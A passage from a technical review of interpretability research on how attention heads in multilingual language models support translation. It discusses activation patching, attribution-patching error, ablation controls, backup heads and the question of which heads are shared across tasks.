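Across 15 languages, four models and three constructions, these directions worked in other languages significantly better than in the controls, which included unrelated constructions. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. The study's hypothesis was that smaller models would share more, since they have less room for separate solutions, but model size had no significant effect of its own. Different heads could write to the same direction in different languages, so a shared direction does not show that the heads are shared. Still, the result agrees with the maps of Gidi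 and colleagues that sharing is a matter of degree and follows the languages' grammar.

To connect this work with translation, researchers could remove the agreement heads while the model translates into Spanish and count the wrong verb endings. If the errors rose as much as they do in Spanish text without a source sentence, writing correct verb forms would be a shared step, even if the heads that carry the meaning or set the language were not shared.

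### How the division develops in training

Checkpoints saved during a model's training make it possible to see when its components take on their roles. Feucht and colleagues computed their scores on checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia. In OLMo-2, several of the heads that become leading concept heads start with high token-copying scores. They seem to copy single tokens before they copy whole words, which would mean that part of the mechanism for translation develops from a mechanism for repetition.

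The pattern is less clear in Pythia, the model in which removing token heads also harmed translation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of copying may not yet be fully separate in Pythia, because it trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other three models trained on at least 2 trillion. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways. A better test would be to repeat the ablations on early and late checkpoints of the same model, such as OLMo-2. If the explanation is right, removing token heads should harm translation only in the early checkpoints.

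Sharing between languages also develops during training. In a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, Gidi and colleagues compared different languages' maps of agreement heads at eight points between 1,000 and 300,000 training steps. The maps tended to become more alike, early and sharply for some pairs of languages and gradually for others. If translation depends on the same heads, a model may translate with language-specific parts early in training and rely on shared ones only later.

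## How the choice of comparison decides which heads are found

A patching score measures the effect of a difference between two prompts. If a head's output is the same under both prompts, patching replaces that output with an identical one, so the indirect effect is zero no matter how much the model relies on the head.

Suppose a head raises the scores of all French words whenever the output should be French. Without it, the model might answer in English. A researcher who patches between two prompts that both ask for French will still measure zero effect for this head. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, makes the general point that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task". Studies of translation use different counterfactual prompts, so they identify heads for different tasks, and any of their lists may omit the components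 that a model uses to read and write in general.

### One prompt, three comparisons

The table uses an invented prompt that contains two example translations from English into French, followed by the sentence "The dog is asleep". It shows what a researcher can miss after changing one part of the prompt.

| Changed part | Same under both prompts | Heads that can score zero |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence, now "The train was late" | French output, the task of translating | Heads that set the output language or require the output to match the source |
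| Target language, now Spanish | Source sentence, the task of translating | Heads that read the English sentence or require the output to match it |
| Example answers, now unrelated French sentences | Source sentence, French output | Heads that read the English sentence or set the output language |

A comparison can expose a head only if the head's output differs between the two prompts, even if the model uses the head in both. Suppose one head carries information about the subject of the source sentence to the end of the prompt. Changing the source sentence from "The dog is asleep" to "The train was late" can expose this head because the subject changes. The same change can miss a head that makes the French verb agree with its subject, because both subjects are singular. To find that head, the researcher would have to compare a singular subject with a plural one, such as "The dog is asleep"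 with "The dogs are asleep".

Brinton and colleagues changed the source sentence, Zhang and colleagues changed the name of the target language, and Lasnier and colleagues changed the example answers. Each choice suits its purpose, but it reveals only the heads that respond to that change. When fewer than 1% or 5% of heads stand out, many more may still take part in translating, and the absence of general grammar heads from the list is not evidence that translation doesn't use them.

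In one check by Lasnier and colleagues, a single example translation was enough for their method to find the leading heads, but with no examples, every head had a low score. They attribute the low scores to the model having no examples from which to infer the task. The low scores also follow from the design, because the two prompts they compare differ only in the examples and are identical without them.

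Using average activations also makes heads for reading harder to find. A head that carries "dog" has the same output under the clean and the counterfactual prompt, but the average over many source sentences doesn't represent any particular animal. Patching in that average would, if anything, make "chien" less likely.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a head that one comparison could find and another could miss. The head is in layer 7 of a 40-layer model. When the model translates between English, French and German, the head attends to the matching word in the earlier language. It doesn't always directly raise the score of the right translation, but on balance it contributes to it. The same head copies repeated strings of random tokens, so it is a general copying head that the model also uses to translate. Changing the source sentence would change what the head attends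 to, so that comparison would probably find it. Changing only the examples could miss it, because the head might attend to the same source word as before and score close to zero.

Even within one study, the counterfactual prompts can isolate different things. Zhang and colleagues list several templates besides the one that replaces the language name with "Nothing". One asks "How do you eat" a word in Chinese instead of how to say it, and another asks for the word's Chinese "flavor" instead of its translation. These prompts remove the task but still name Chinese, whereas "Nothing" removes the language too. The researchers required the altered prompts to be about as fluent as the originals, with perplexity within 15%, and people to agree in over 90% of cases that the prompt no longer asked for a translation. Both checks are sensible, but a prompt can pass them whether it removes only the task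 or the language as well.

### Different lists for the same model

Lasnier and colleagues also ran their search on Llama-2-7B, the model that Zhang and colleagues had studied, and compared the results for English to Chinese. Four of the earlier study's top five heads (30.18, 14.10, 12.17 and 16.26, where the first number is the layer) were classed as language heads. Its eighth-ranked head, 15.9, was the third-strongest equivalence head. This is roughly what one would expect, because replacing the name of the target language in the prompt mostly exposes heads that carry information about the target language.

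But the earlier study's most important head, 31.8, had a score close to zero. Lasnier and colleagues offer no explanation. One possibility lies in the measures. Zhang and colleagues recorded the change in the correct word's logit, while Lasnier and colleagues recorded the change in its log-probability, which also depends on the logits of all other words:

$$\log p(y) = \ell_y - \log \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$$

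If a head adds 1 to every logit, the correct word's logit rises by 1 but its probability stays the same. Head 31.8 is in the model's last layer, so it may raise the logits of many words at once. Other differences between the studies could also be responsible. One study patched in the spoiling direction and the other in the restoring direction, and one used single words while the other used sentences with five examples. A researcher could settle this by computing both measures for head 31.8 under both pairs of prompts.

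In 2024, Wang and colleagues identified 12 heads in Llama-2-7B by scoring entire reference translations. Three of their top five are also among the five strongest equivalence heads for English to Chinese on Lasnier and colleagues' lists. Those lists include none of the token alignment heads that Liu and colleagues found in a Qwen model. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this absence to the different aim of Liu's search, and they take the overlaps as a sign that their method extends the work on single words to sentences. That seems fair for the language heads, but the missing top head suggests that the agreement depends on what the methods have in common.

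The choice of token position has less effect on which heads are found. Lasnier and colleagues replaced their KL-based choice with the first token, the third token and a random one, and the leading heads of both kinds stayed similar. This is easy to understand for language heads, because the first word usually shows which language the model is writing, but the researchers were surprised that it also held for equivalence heads. In steering, the smallest models did better with heads found at later or random positions. All of these tests use the same two pairs of prompts, so they don't show whether the lists are stable across comparisons.

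### Noise, replaced words and the choice of measure

The problem predates the work on translation. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words, as Meng and colleagues did, and replacing those words with similar ones.

In one of their tests, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. The researchers either replaced "45" with "01" or added noise to it, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. They describe the two resulting sets of heads as "mostly disjoint", but when they measured the effect by the difference between the logits of correct and incorrect years, each method detected five heads that help with the task,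 three of which (7.10, 9.1 and 10.4) were the same.

Another of their results is more directly relevant to translation, because it depends only on which word changes. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found three *name-mover* heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and four *S-inhibition* heads, which keep the name movers from copying the repeated name.

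| Names replaced | Name movers found | S-inhibition heads found |
|---|---|---|
| The second "John", now "Mary" | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| The first "John" and "Mary", now two unrelated names | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

Both rows use the same model, the same sentences and the same measure, the logit difference. Two teams that each made only one of these replacements could have published almost entirely different accounts of how the model completes the sentence. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several replacements for this reason. For translation, that would mean changing the source sentence, the language and the examples one at a time, while keeping the model and the measure fixed.

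The choice of measure can also hide heads that the comparison would otherwise reveal. Two heads in GPT-2 small make the correct name less likely. When the second "John" in the prompt is changed to "Mary", the original answer has a probability of only 0.03, so restoring one of these heads can lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring head 11.10 lowers it by 0.022, too little to reach the detection threshold, but the head is easy to detect using the logit difference. The concept-head score of Feucht and colleagues is also a difference in probabilities, so it may miss heads that work against copying a word.

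The logit difference also does not detect a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Zhang and Nanda count this as an advantage, but it could be a problem in a search for shared components, because a head that raises the logits of all French words may be what translation and ordinary French text have in common.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Two different lists of heads may not mean that the model works in two different ways. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task fixed and varying only how common the words were. They studied circuits, which are sets of components and the connections between them.

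In the copying task, the model should predict D after a sequence such as A B C D, some other tokens and then A B C. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that drew tokens according to their frequency. They searched for circuits with ACDC, a program that removes the connections with the smallest measured effect. Running it three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

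The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the others. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Activations from different bands were also interchangeable. Circuits differed even between repeated runs on the same band, where word frequency could not explain the difference. Makou and colleagues conclude that the program picks one of many subgraphs that do the same thing, presumably because the model has redundant routes and small differences determine which survive pruning.

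This negative result is informative only if the test can detect a real difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and another that required recalling a memorised pair. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and their procedure then detected the difference. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave much the same result as the copying task. The tests could still have missed a circuit's advantage on its own band if that advantage was no more than about one to three percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. They also did not cover specialisation at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

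The lists for Llama-2-7B may therefore differ partly by chance or because some heads are interchangeable. However, Makou and colleagues varied only the tokens, while the translation studies examined different aspects of the task. Language heads and equivalence heads are unlikely to be two versions of the same mechanism, because removing them causes different errors. To find out whether two published lists are interchangeable, researchers would have to swap them, for instance by steering sentence translation with the heads found on single words.

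The level of detail of the intervention also matters. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in a circuit, instead of only the selected ones, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points and the circuits looked far more complete than they were. Intervening on a whole head likewise affects all its outgoing connections, so it would not reveal whether translation and a grammar test use the head through different connections.

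### Why gradient estimates go wrong

The disagreements described so far would remain even if every patch were computed exactly. Attribution patching adds another source of error because it assumes that the slope of the score is constant between a head's two activations.

Suppose that only two French words are possible and that *a* is the amount by which the right word's logit exceeds the wrong one's. The log-probability of the right word is

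$$M(a) = -\log(1 + e^{-a})$$

On the original prompt *a* is 5, so the right word has a probability of 99.3%. Patching one head lowers *a* to −1 and the probability to 26.9%. The log-probability falls from −0.01 to −1.31, and the head's true effect is 1.31. But the slope of the log-probability at *a* = 5 is 0.0067. Multiplying that slope by the change of 6 gives an estimated effect of 0.04, less than a thirtieth of the true one.

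The general problem is *curvature*, meaning that the slope changes between the two activations. *Saturation* is the case where the curve is almost flat at the starting point, as when the model is already nearly certain of the right word. Starting from the other end doesn't solve the problem, because at *a* = −1 the slope is 0.73 and the estimate is 4.39, more than three times too large.

*Cancellation* occurs when a head affects the score by two routes that work against each other. If the direct route has a slope of 2.0 and the route through a later head has a slope of −1.9, the estimated effect of changing the head's activation by 1 is only 0.1. But if the later head soon reaches its limit and contributes only −0.9, the true effect is 1.1. Because the two slopes nearly cancel, even a modest error in one can make an important head look irrelevant.

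### Measuring and correcting the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced where most of the error comes from. They write the effect of changing an activation *a* by *δ* as

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The first term on the right is the attribution-patching estimate. *H* contains the second derivatives, and Φ is the remainder. The middle term is usually the largest part of the error, and computing it takes only one more backward pass.

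Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component itself. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network between the component and the output was 2 to 66 times as large, and that the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. When they corrected the estimates with the local curvature, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. Most of the error comes from how the later layers respond to the patch.

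They use the middle term in two ways. Divided by the first term, it gives a reliability score that flags doubtful estimates before anyone has run an exact patch. Added to the first term, it gives a corrected estimate. If the change is large, they split it into several equal steps and correct each one. In the example with two French words, the successive estimates are:

| Method | Estimated effect |
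|---|---|
| Slope only (attribution patching) | 0.04 |
| Slope and curvature, one step | 0.16 |
| Slope and curvature, two steps | 0.88 |
| Slope and curvature, five steps | 1.25 |
| Exact patch | 1.31 |

The reliability score in this example is about 3. Zhang and Wang recommend treating anything above 0.3 as suspect. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that far off.

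They tested the corrections on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The next table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks involve the sentences with the repeated name, the sentences about years, and recalling facts.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
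|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, repeated name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, repeated name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, repeated name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction's gains are uneven. It hardly helps for factual recall, and for Pythia-410M a single step more than doubles the error because the change in activation is too large for one step. Zhang and Wang write that the one-step correction lowers the error on attention heads by 72–90%, but only one of the 14 model-task pairs in their main comparison shows a reduction of that size. The five-step version is more convincing. With the same amount of computation, it is at least as accurate as averaging the slope over ten points, as Brinkmann and colleagues did for grammatical features.

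Brinton and colleagues estimated the effect of every head on translation in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody seems to have measured the error for translation, and it could be larger, because they replaced a whole source sentence, whereas Zhang and Wang changed single words. Brinton and colleagues' list of the most important heads is probably more reliable than their estimates of effect size. On the repeated-name task in GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads, but it underestimated the effect of head 4.11 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. A similar error could keep a head that matters for translation off the list, and later ablation of the listed heads would not reveal the omission.

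Patching the ten leading heads exactly would take about 56,000 runs for the 5,600 examples, a hundredth of the number needed to patch every head. This would correct the sizes of the reported effects. To find heads that the estimate missed, the researchers would also have to check those with a high reliability score or a random sample of the rest.

### Activations that no prompt produces

An exact patch uses values from real runs, but it may combine them in a way that no prompt would produce. When a researcher replaces one head's output with its value from "The train was late", that head carries information about a train while the others still carry information about a dog.

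Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a simple geometric example to show how patching can create vectors that a network never produces itself. Suppose a layer's vector has two numbers and always lies within a distance of 1 from the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible. Patching the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the layer's range. They prove that, with enough patches of this kind, the same thing happens for any set of possible vectors except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common interventions in real networks and found that each produced vectors that differed from the network's usual ones, even where the intervention changed the output as intended.

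Whether an unusual patched vector matters depends on how later layers use it. If they ignore the unusual part, the patch is harmless for most claims about behaviour. Otherwise, the patch can work for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. On real inputs of class A, one of two hidden units is active. When they add the average difference between the classes to an input of class B, the network switches to A as expected. But for one of the two class B inputs, the patched vector activates only a third unit, which is inactive on every real input. The experiment therefore reveals little about how the network normally produces class A, even though it seems to confirm that the added direction does so. When they move the patched vector back into the region that real class A vectors occupy, the switch disappears.

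The same patch can also be harmless in one context but not in another. In an extended version of the network, an extra input represents the context. The patched network still answers A when this input is low but switches to a third class at 0.75, whereas the unpatched network needs a value of at least 1 to switch. A study of shared components compares the effects of an intervention in two contexts, translation and a monolingual task. A difference between them might therefore come from how the unnatural state affects the network in each context, rather than from how much the task normally depends on the head.

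Researchers have several partial remedies. They can move the patched vector back towards vectors that the model produces on real inputs, as in the small network. For methods that learn which directions to swap, Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls each patched vector towards the average of real vectors with the intended properties. This reduced the mismatch in a language model with 7 billion parameters without making the interventions less accurate. In an artificial task, a modified version of the penalty also helped the learned directions work on classes outside the training set. However, a hidden unit can still become active when the mismatch is smaller. The penalty also does not apply directly to patching a head, because that method learns no directions.

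Well-chosen prompts give more reliable comparisons than noise does. Zhang and Nanda found that on normal sentences the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, but with noise added to the prompt they split it between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it when the researchers had replaced a name instead. Translation studies mostly use real words and sentences, which avoids the damage from noise. Patching can still create odd combinations of activations, so Grant and colleagues also advise researchers to report how far their patched vectors lie from natural ones and to repeat each intervention in different contexts. For a translation head, one could measure how far the patched residual vector at the colon lies from those on ordinary prompts, and test whether the head's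 effect holds with other source sentences and other examples.

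## What it shows when removing heads harms both tasks

Brinton and colleagues removed the translation heads and measured performance on translation, general knowledge and grammar to test whether tasks in one language also need those heads. Their case for shared heads rests mainly on this experiment, but the three measures don't support it equally well.

### Ten heads, two tasks

For each of eight target languages, they averaged every head's estimated effect over the seven translation directions into that language and selected the ten heads with the largest average effect in favour of the correct translation. They replaced the outputs of all ten at once, at every token position, with each head's average output over translation prompts, and had the model translate the FLORES sentences again. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads from the same layers.

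Removing the ten selected heads lowered BLEU in all eight languages, in both Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, by roughly twice as much as removing ten random heads from the same layers. So heads that the researchers picked with a gradient estimate at a single token do matter for whole translations. But a good part of the loss would have occurred with almost any ten heads from those layers.

They then removed the same heads while the model answered 400 GlobalMMLU questions per language. This shrank the margin between the right answer and a random wrong one, again by more than removing random heads did. Brinton and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that translation and monolingual tasks reuse the same computations. The result meets the weaker standard for sharing, an effect on both tasks that exceeds a control, but only for the ten heads as a group. Some of the ten might carry the meaning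 of the source sentence and play no part in answering questions, while one or two others might cause the whole loss on GlobalMMLU. Removing the heads one at a time would show whether any single head affects both tasks.

Both tasks also require the model to read a prompt and then produce an answer that depends on something earlier in it, a similarity that has little to do with language. A head that retrieves the relevant content for the answer could serve both tasks, even if the model doesn't need it to continue an ordinary French text. A grammar test doesn't have this structure, so it is a useful check of this explanation.

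### The grammar test

The table gives the change in the MultiBLiMP margin after removal. Before it, the margin averaged 8.64 in Llama and 7.08 in Aya.

| Language | Llama, ten selected heads | Llama, random heads | Aya, ten selected heads | Aya, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | −0.055 | −0.066 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| German | −0.111 | −0.019 | −0.037 | −0.026 |
| English | −0.025 | −0.095 | −0.009 | −0.006 |
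| French | −0.072 | −0.087 | −0.008 | +0.026 |
| Hebrew | −0.075 | +0.018 | −0.015 | −0.050 |
| Hindi | −0.155 | −0.188 | −0.094 | −0.162 |
| Spanish | −0.105 | −0.093 | −0.017 | −0.031 |
| Turkish | −0.138 | −0.027 | −0.005 | −0.085 |
| Mean | −0.092 | −0.069 | −0.026 | −0.045 |

All these changes are small. The mean loss from removing the selected heads is about 1% of the margin in Llama and 0.4% in Aya, and in Aya removing random heads caused a larger loss.

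Brinton and colleagues concede that removing the selected heads had about the same effect as removing random ones, but they argue that the direction of the effect matters because removing the selected heads lowered the margin in every language in both models. However, removing random heads also lowered it in seven of the eight languages in each model. If removing any ten heads from these layers had a seven-in-eight chance of lowering the margin, and the languages were independent, the margin would fall in all eight languages about a third of the time. Comparing the size of the drop within each language is more informative. Removing the selected heads lowered the margin more than removing random ones in four of the eight languages in Llama and three in Aya, about as often as expected by chance.

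The grammar test therefore gives no evidence that the ten heads are shared. Brinton and colleagues write, when introducing the experiments, that the leading translation heads "strongly mediate" a model's ability to produce grammatical text in one language, but this table doesn't support that claim. In a footnote, they say more cautiously that the heads are not completely task-agnostic.

### Heads that oppose the correct translation

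The researchers got a clearer result when they removed the ten heads at the opposite end of the ranking, which most strongly made the correct translation less likely. In Llama, this raised the grammar margin by 0.179 on average, while removing random heads from the same layers changed it by −0.006. In Aya, the corresponding changes were +0.072 and −0.024. The margin rose in all eight languages in both models, and was always higher than after removing random heads.

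These heads do seem to affect both tasks, though perhaps not through anything specific to language. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, cite earlier work on a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Such a head makes the model less confident in general, so it would lower the probability of both a correct translation and a correct verb form. Removing it would widen the gaps between the scores of likely and unlikely words. In Llama, the margin grew by 2%, which a slight sharpening of all the model's predictions would be enough to explain. If so, the model should also have become more confident in its wrong answers, which is easy to check.

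### What replaces the removed output

Brinton and colleagues describe averaging only over translation prompts, and say they removed "the same heads" in the monolingual tests. If they used the same averages there, each head fed a typical translation signal into every token of a grammar sentence or quiz question. Such an average may add a signal as well as remove one, as in Lasnier and colleagues' steering experiments, though they selected their heads using a different comparison.

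Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to measure how far a replacement value departs from what the prompt would produce. They take two matched prompts, such as a true and a false version of the same statement. With *a* as a component's activation on the original prompt and *a′* as its activation on the partner, they define the dose of a replacement value *v* as

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

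A dose of 1 keeps the component's original activation, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's. Only a dose of 0 removes the component's distinction between the two prompts and does nothing else, because it sets the activation to the midpoint between the two.

Suppose a head's activation is 6 after a singular subject and 4 after a plural one, and the researcher wants to remove the information about number from the head's activation on the singular sentence.

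| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Average over similar grammar sentences | 5 | 0 |
| Activation from the plural sentence | 4 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |
| Average over translation prompts | 9 | +4 |

In this invented case, zeroing the head pushes its output far beyond the value for a plural subject, and the translation average makes the subject look four times as singular as before. With a translation average of 1, the dose would be −4. Ahmad and colleagues point out that even an average from the right task gives a dose of 0 only on average, because a small error in *v* becomes a large dose for pairs that differ little.

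The choice of replacement value doesn't always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, set components to zero in six tasks, then repeated the experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions. For the translation heads, the obvious fix is to compute the averages for each monolingual test from that test's own prompts. If the loss on GlobalMMLU stayed larger than the control's, the translation signal could not be the cause.

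The patching and ablation experiments also intervened at different positions. The researchers selected the heads by their effect at the final colon but then replaced their outputs at every token, including those of the source sentence and the quiz question. A head may do something different at earlier tokens, and the ablation removes that function too. The loss on GlobalMMLU could therefore come from a function that the patching experiment never examined. The head would still count as shared in the weak sense, but the result would provide little evidence about whether translation reuses the computation for which the head was selected.

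### The choice of random heads

Taking the random heads from the same layers has a drawback when the important heads are concentrated in a few layers. Llama's top ten, for example, are all in layers 13 and 14, which have 64 heads between them. If the ten heads selected for a target language are also all there, ten heads drawn at random will include one or two of them on average, unless they are excluded from the draw. Brinton and colleagues don't mention excluding them. Other heads in the two layers may also contribute to translation.

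Such overlap makes removing the control heads too harmful, so the selected heads look less important than they are. It may explain why removing the random heads lowered BLEU half as much as removing the selected ones, and it could hide a real effect on grammar. Li and Subramani avoid the problem by drawing controls only from outside the set under study, with the same number of attention heads and MLPs as that set.

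Removing random heads can also disturb the model too little to be a fair control. Heads that stand out in patching may have unusually large outputs, and replacing a large output disturbs the later layers more, whatever information it carries. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a study of three heads in GPT-2 small. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, in how much their removal hurt task performance, and in how much it shifted the model's output. For translation, one could look for ten other heads whose removal lowers BLEU as much as removing the selected ten, then compare the drops in GlobalMMLU scores. That would test whether the selected heads matter more for question answering than other heads that are equally important for translation.

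### When removing a useful head does no harm

Suppose two heads, A and B, each carry the word "dog" to the end of the prompt, and either is enough. The log-probability of "chien" is −2 if at least one of them carries "dog" and −8 if neither does.

| Intervention | Log-probability of "chien" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the "horse" prompt | rises from −8 to −2 | 6 |
| Restore B in the "horse" prompt | rises from −8 to −2 | 6 |
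| Remove A from the "dog" prompt | stays at −2 | 0 |
| Remove B from the "dog" prompt | stays at −2 | 0 |
| Remove both from the "dog" prompt | falls from −2 to −8 | 6 |

Suppose heads A and B can each take over from the other in translation, so patching either restores the whole answer and removing either alone does nothing. Suppose the model also uses A in a grammar test, where B can't take over, and removing A lowers the grammar margin from 3 to 1. A researcher who relied on single ablations would conclude that A is used for grammar but not translation, although the model uses it for both. If B could take over in the grammar test but not in translation, they would conclude that A is specific to translation.

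Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the gap between the two kinds of patch a name and a formula. For a head *z* and a measure *m*, the interaction is

$$\mathrm{INT} = m(x_{\text{clean}}) - m(x_{\text{cf}};\ z \leftarrow z_{\text{clean}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}};\ z \leftarrow z_{\text{cf}}) + m(x_{\text{cf}})$$

The effect of spoiling a head equals the effect of restoring it plus this interaction. For head A, the interaction is −2 + 2 + 2 − 8 = −6 and the restoring effect is 6, so the spoiling effect is 0. A negative interaction like this is typical of a head with a substitute.

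Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by both effects in several models. The rankings were almost identical when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, with a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small. For prompts that differed more, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in a larger GPT-2 model. Brinton and colleagues swap an entire source sentence, so restoring heads might well give a different top ten from the spoiling patch they estimated. Scores for single heads also don't predict what happens when a researcher removes several. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from a counterfactual prompt did less damage than replacing the outputs of only the 26 heads known to perform the task.

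Real models have such substitutes. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three of GPT-2 small's name-mover heads lowers the margin between the right and the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

A backup that does nothing while the main heads work can look just like an irrelevant head, since neither has any effect on the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each remaining head twice, with the main heads in place and with them removed, and score it by how much its effect grows:

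$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid \text{main heads removed}) - E(u \mid \text{main heads present})$$

*E* is the size of the change in the model's predictions when head *u* is removed. The paper evaluates a ranking of heads by the probability that it places a known backup above another head. This probability was 0.94 for the paper's score and 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The 0.94 dropped to 0.40 when the 16 matched sets were removed instead of the real name-copying heads, so the backups respond to the loss of the name-copying heads in particular and not to damage in general.

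One could apply the same procedure to the ten translation heads. If removing them made other heads important for grammar but not for translation, the small losses on MultiBLiMP would be due to those other heads compensating, and the ten might still be shared by both tasks.

### Backups and counterweights

Researchers have known for some years that language models partly compensate for removed components, an effect called self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues propose that the compensating components are *counterweights*, which always oppose the main component's signal. When the signal weakens, so does the opposition, and the output suffers less than expected. They dispute the usual description, in which a component detects a loss and starts compensating for it.

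To test this, they had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. One or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect in each model. The researchers changed these neurons' signal by graded doses and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

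where own is what component *r* contributes when the signal is absent, and the slope *γ* gives its response to the signal. A switch that turns on only after a loss would produce a bend. Of the 68 components, 52 had a negative slope and were therefore counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the response to doses that the researchers had held back. The work covers only a true-or-false judgement at a single token, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether it extends to generated text such as a translation.

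If it does, the heads that oppose the correct translation may be offsetting those that favour it. Removing the ten favourable heads would then weaken the opposing heads too, and the drop in BLEU would understate what the ten contribute in the intact model.

Counterweights may be only part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt in Pythia-410M, one after another. By the tenth removal, suppression by other heads had fallen almost to zero, as expected if those heads act as counterweights, but backup heads also contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backups didn't reproduce this increase, so backups may respond to a loss through more indirect routes.

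### Contrast and level

Patching and ablation can disagree even in a network without backups or counterweights. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network in which each component adds its contribution independently and the sum decides between two answers. Let $\alpha_i(x)$ be the strength of component *i* on input *x*, and $\beta_i$ the weight with which it counts towards the answer. Patching the component from input A into input B changes the sum by

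$$\beta_i \left[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\right]$$

while removing it on input B changes the sum by

$$-\beta_i\, \alpha_i(x_B)$$

The effect of patching depends on how much the component's activation differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on its activation on only one of them. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

Suppose a positive sum means "chien" and a negative one means "cheval". Two heads each contribute 1 when the source mentions a dog and −0.5 when it mentions a horse, and nothing else contributes. The sums are 2 and −1, so both translations are right. Patching one head from the dog sentence into the horse sentence adds 1.5, which gives 0.5, and the model writes "chien". Removing that head instead adds only 0.5, which gives −0.5, and the model still writes "cheval". Patching either head alone can therefore change the answer, even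 though the model can translate correctly without that head.

Conversely, patching a head that contributes 3 on both inputs changes nothing, but removing it shifts both sums by 3. The head might support French words in general, or later layers might rely on its steady output. An ablation can therefore overstate how much a head contributes to a particular task. Mean ablation reduces this problem if the average comes from the same kind of prompt.

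Real transformers break the theorem's assumptions because a head's output feeds into the MLP of its own layer and everything after it. Khemais also removed directions from the weights instead of substituting averages. He trained small transformers to look up values in a list and tested the predictions on them. In one of them, patching a single MLP changed the answer in 85% of cases, but removing the corresponding directions from its weights left 57% of answers correct. Across 39 combinations of removed components, the idealised model predicted the network's answers less accurately when the components interacted more.

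In one of these networks, which handled two types of query, removing a second component reversed which type failed. After Khemais removed one head, the network gave the same kind of wrong answer to 93% of the test queries of the first type but still got 96% of the second type right. When he also removed the MLP in that layer, accuracy on the first type recovered to 99.7%, and the network failed on 98% of the second. Whether the damage seems specific to the first type or the second therefore depends on whether the MLP is removed along with the head, which could mislead any study that compares damage to two tasks. Only one of the five networks he trained on this task behaved this way. In Llama, Brinton and colleagues varied the number of removed heads for German, English and French and found that the effect changed steadily in one direction, so there is no sign of such a reversal in those three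 languages.

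## How much overlap is needed to call a component shared

Researchers can also look for shared components without comparing losses, by selecting the most important heads for each task separately and counting those that appear on both lists. The count is hard to interpret by itself, because two lists will share a few heads by chance, and many if they consist of heads that every task needs.

### The Jaccard index and chance

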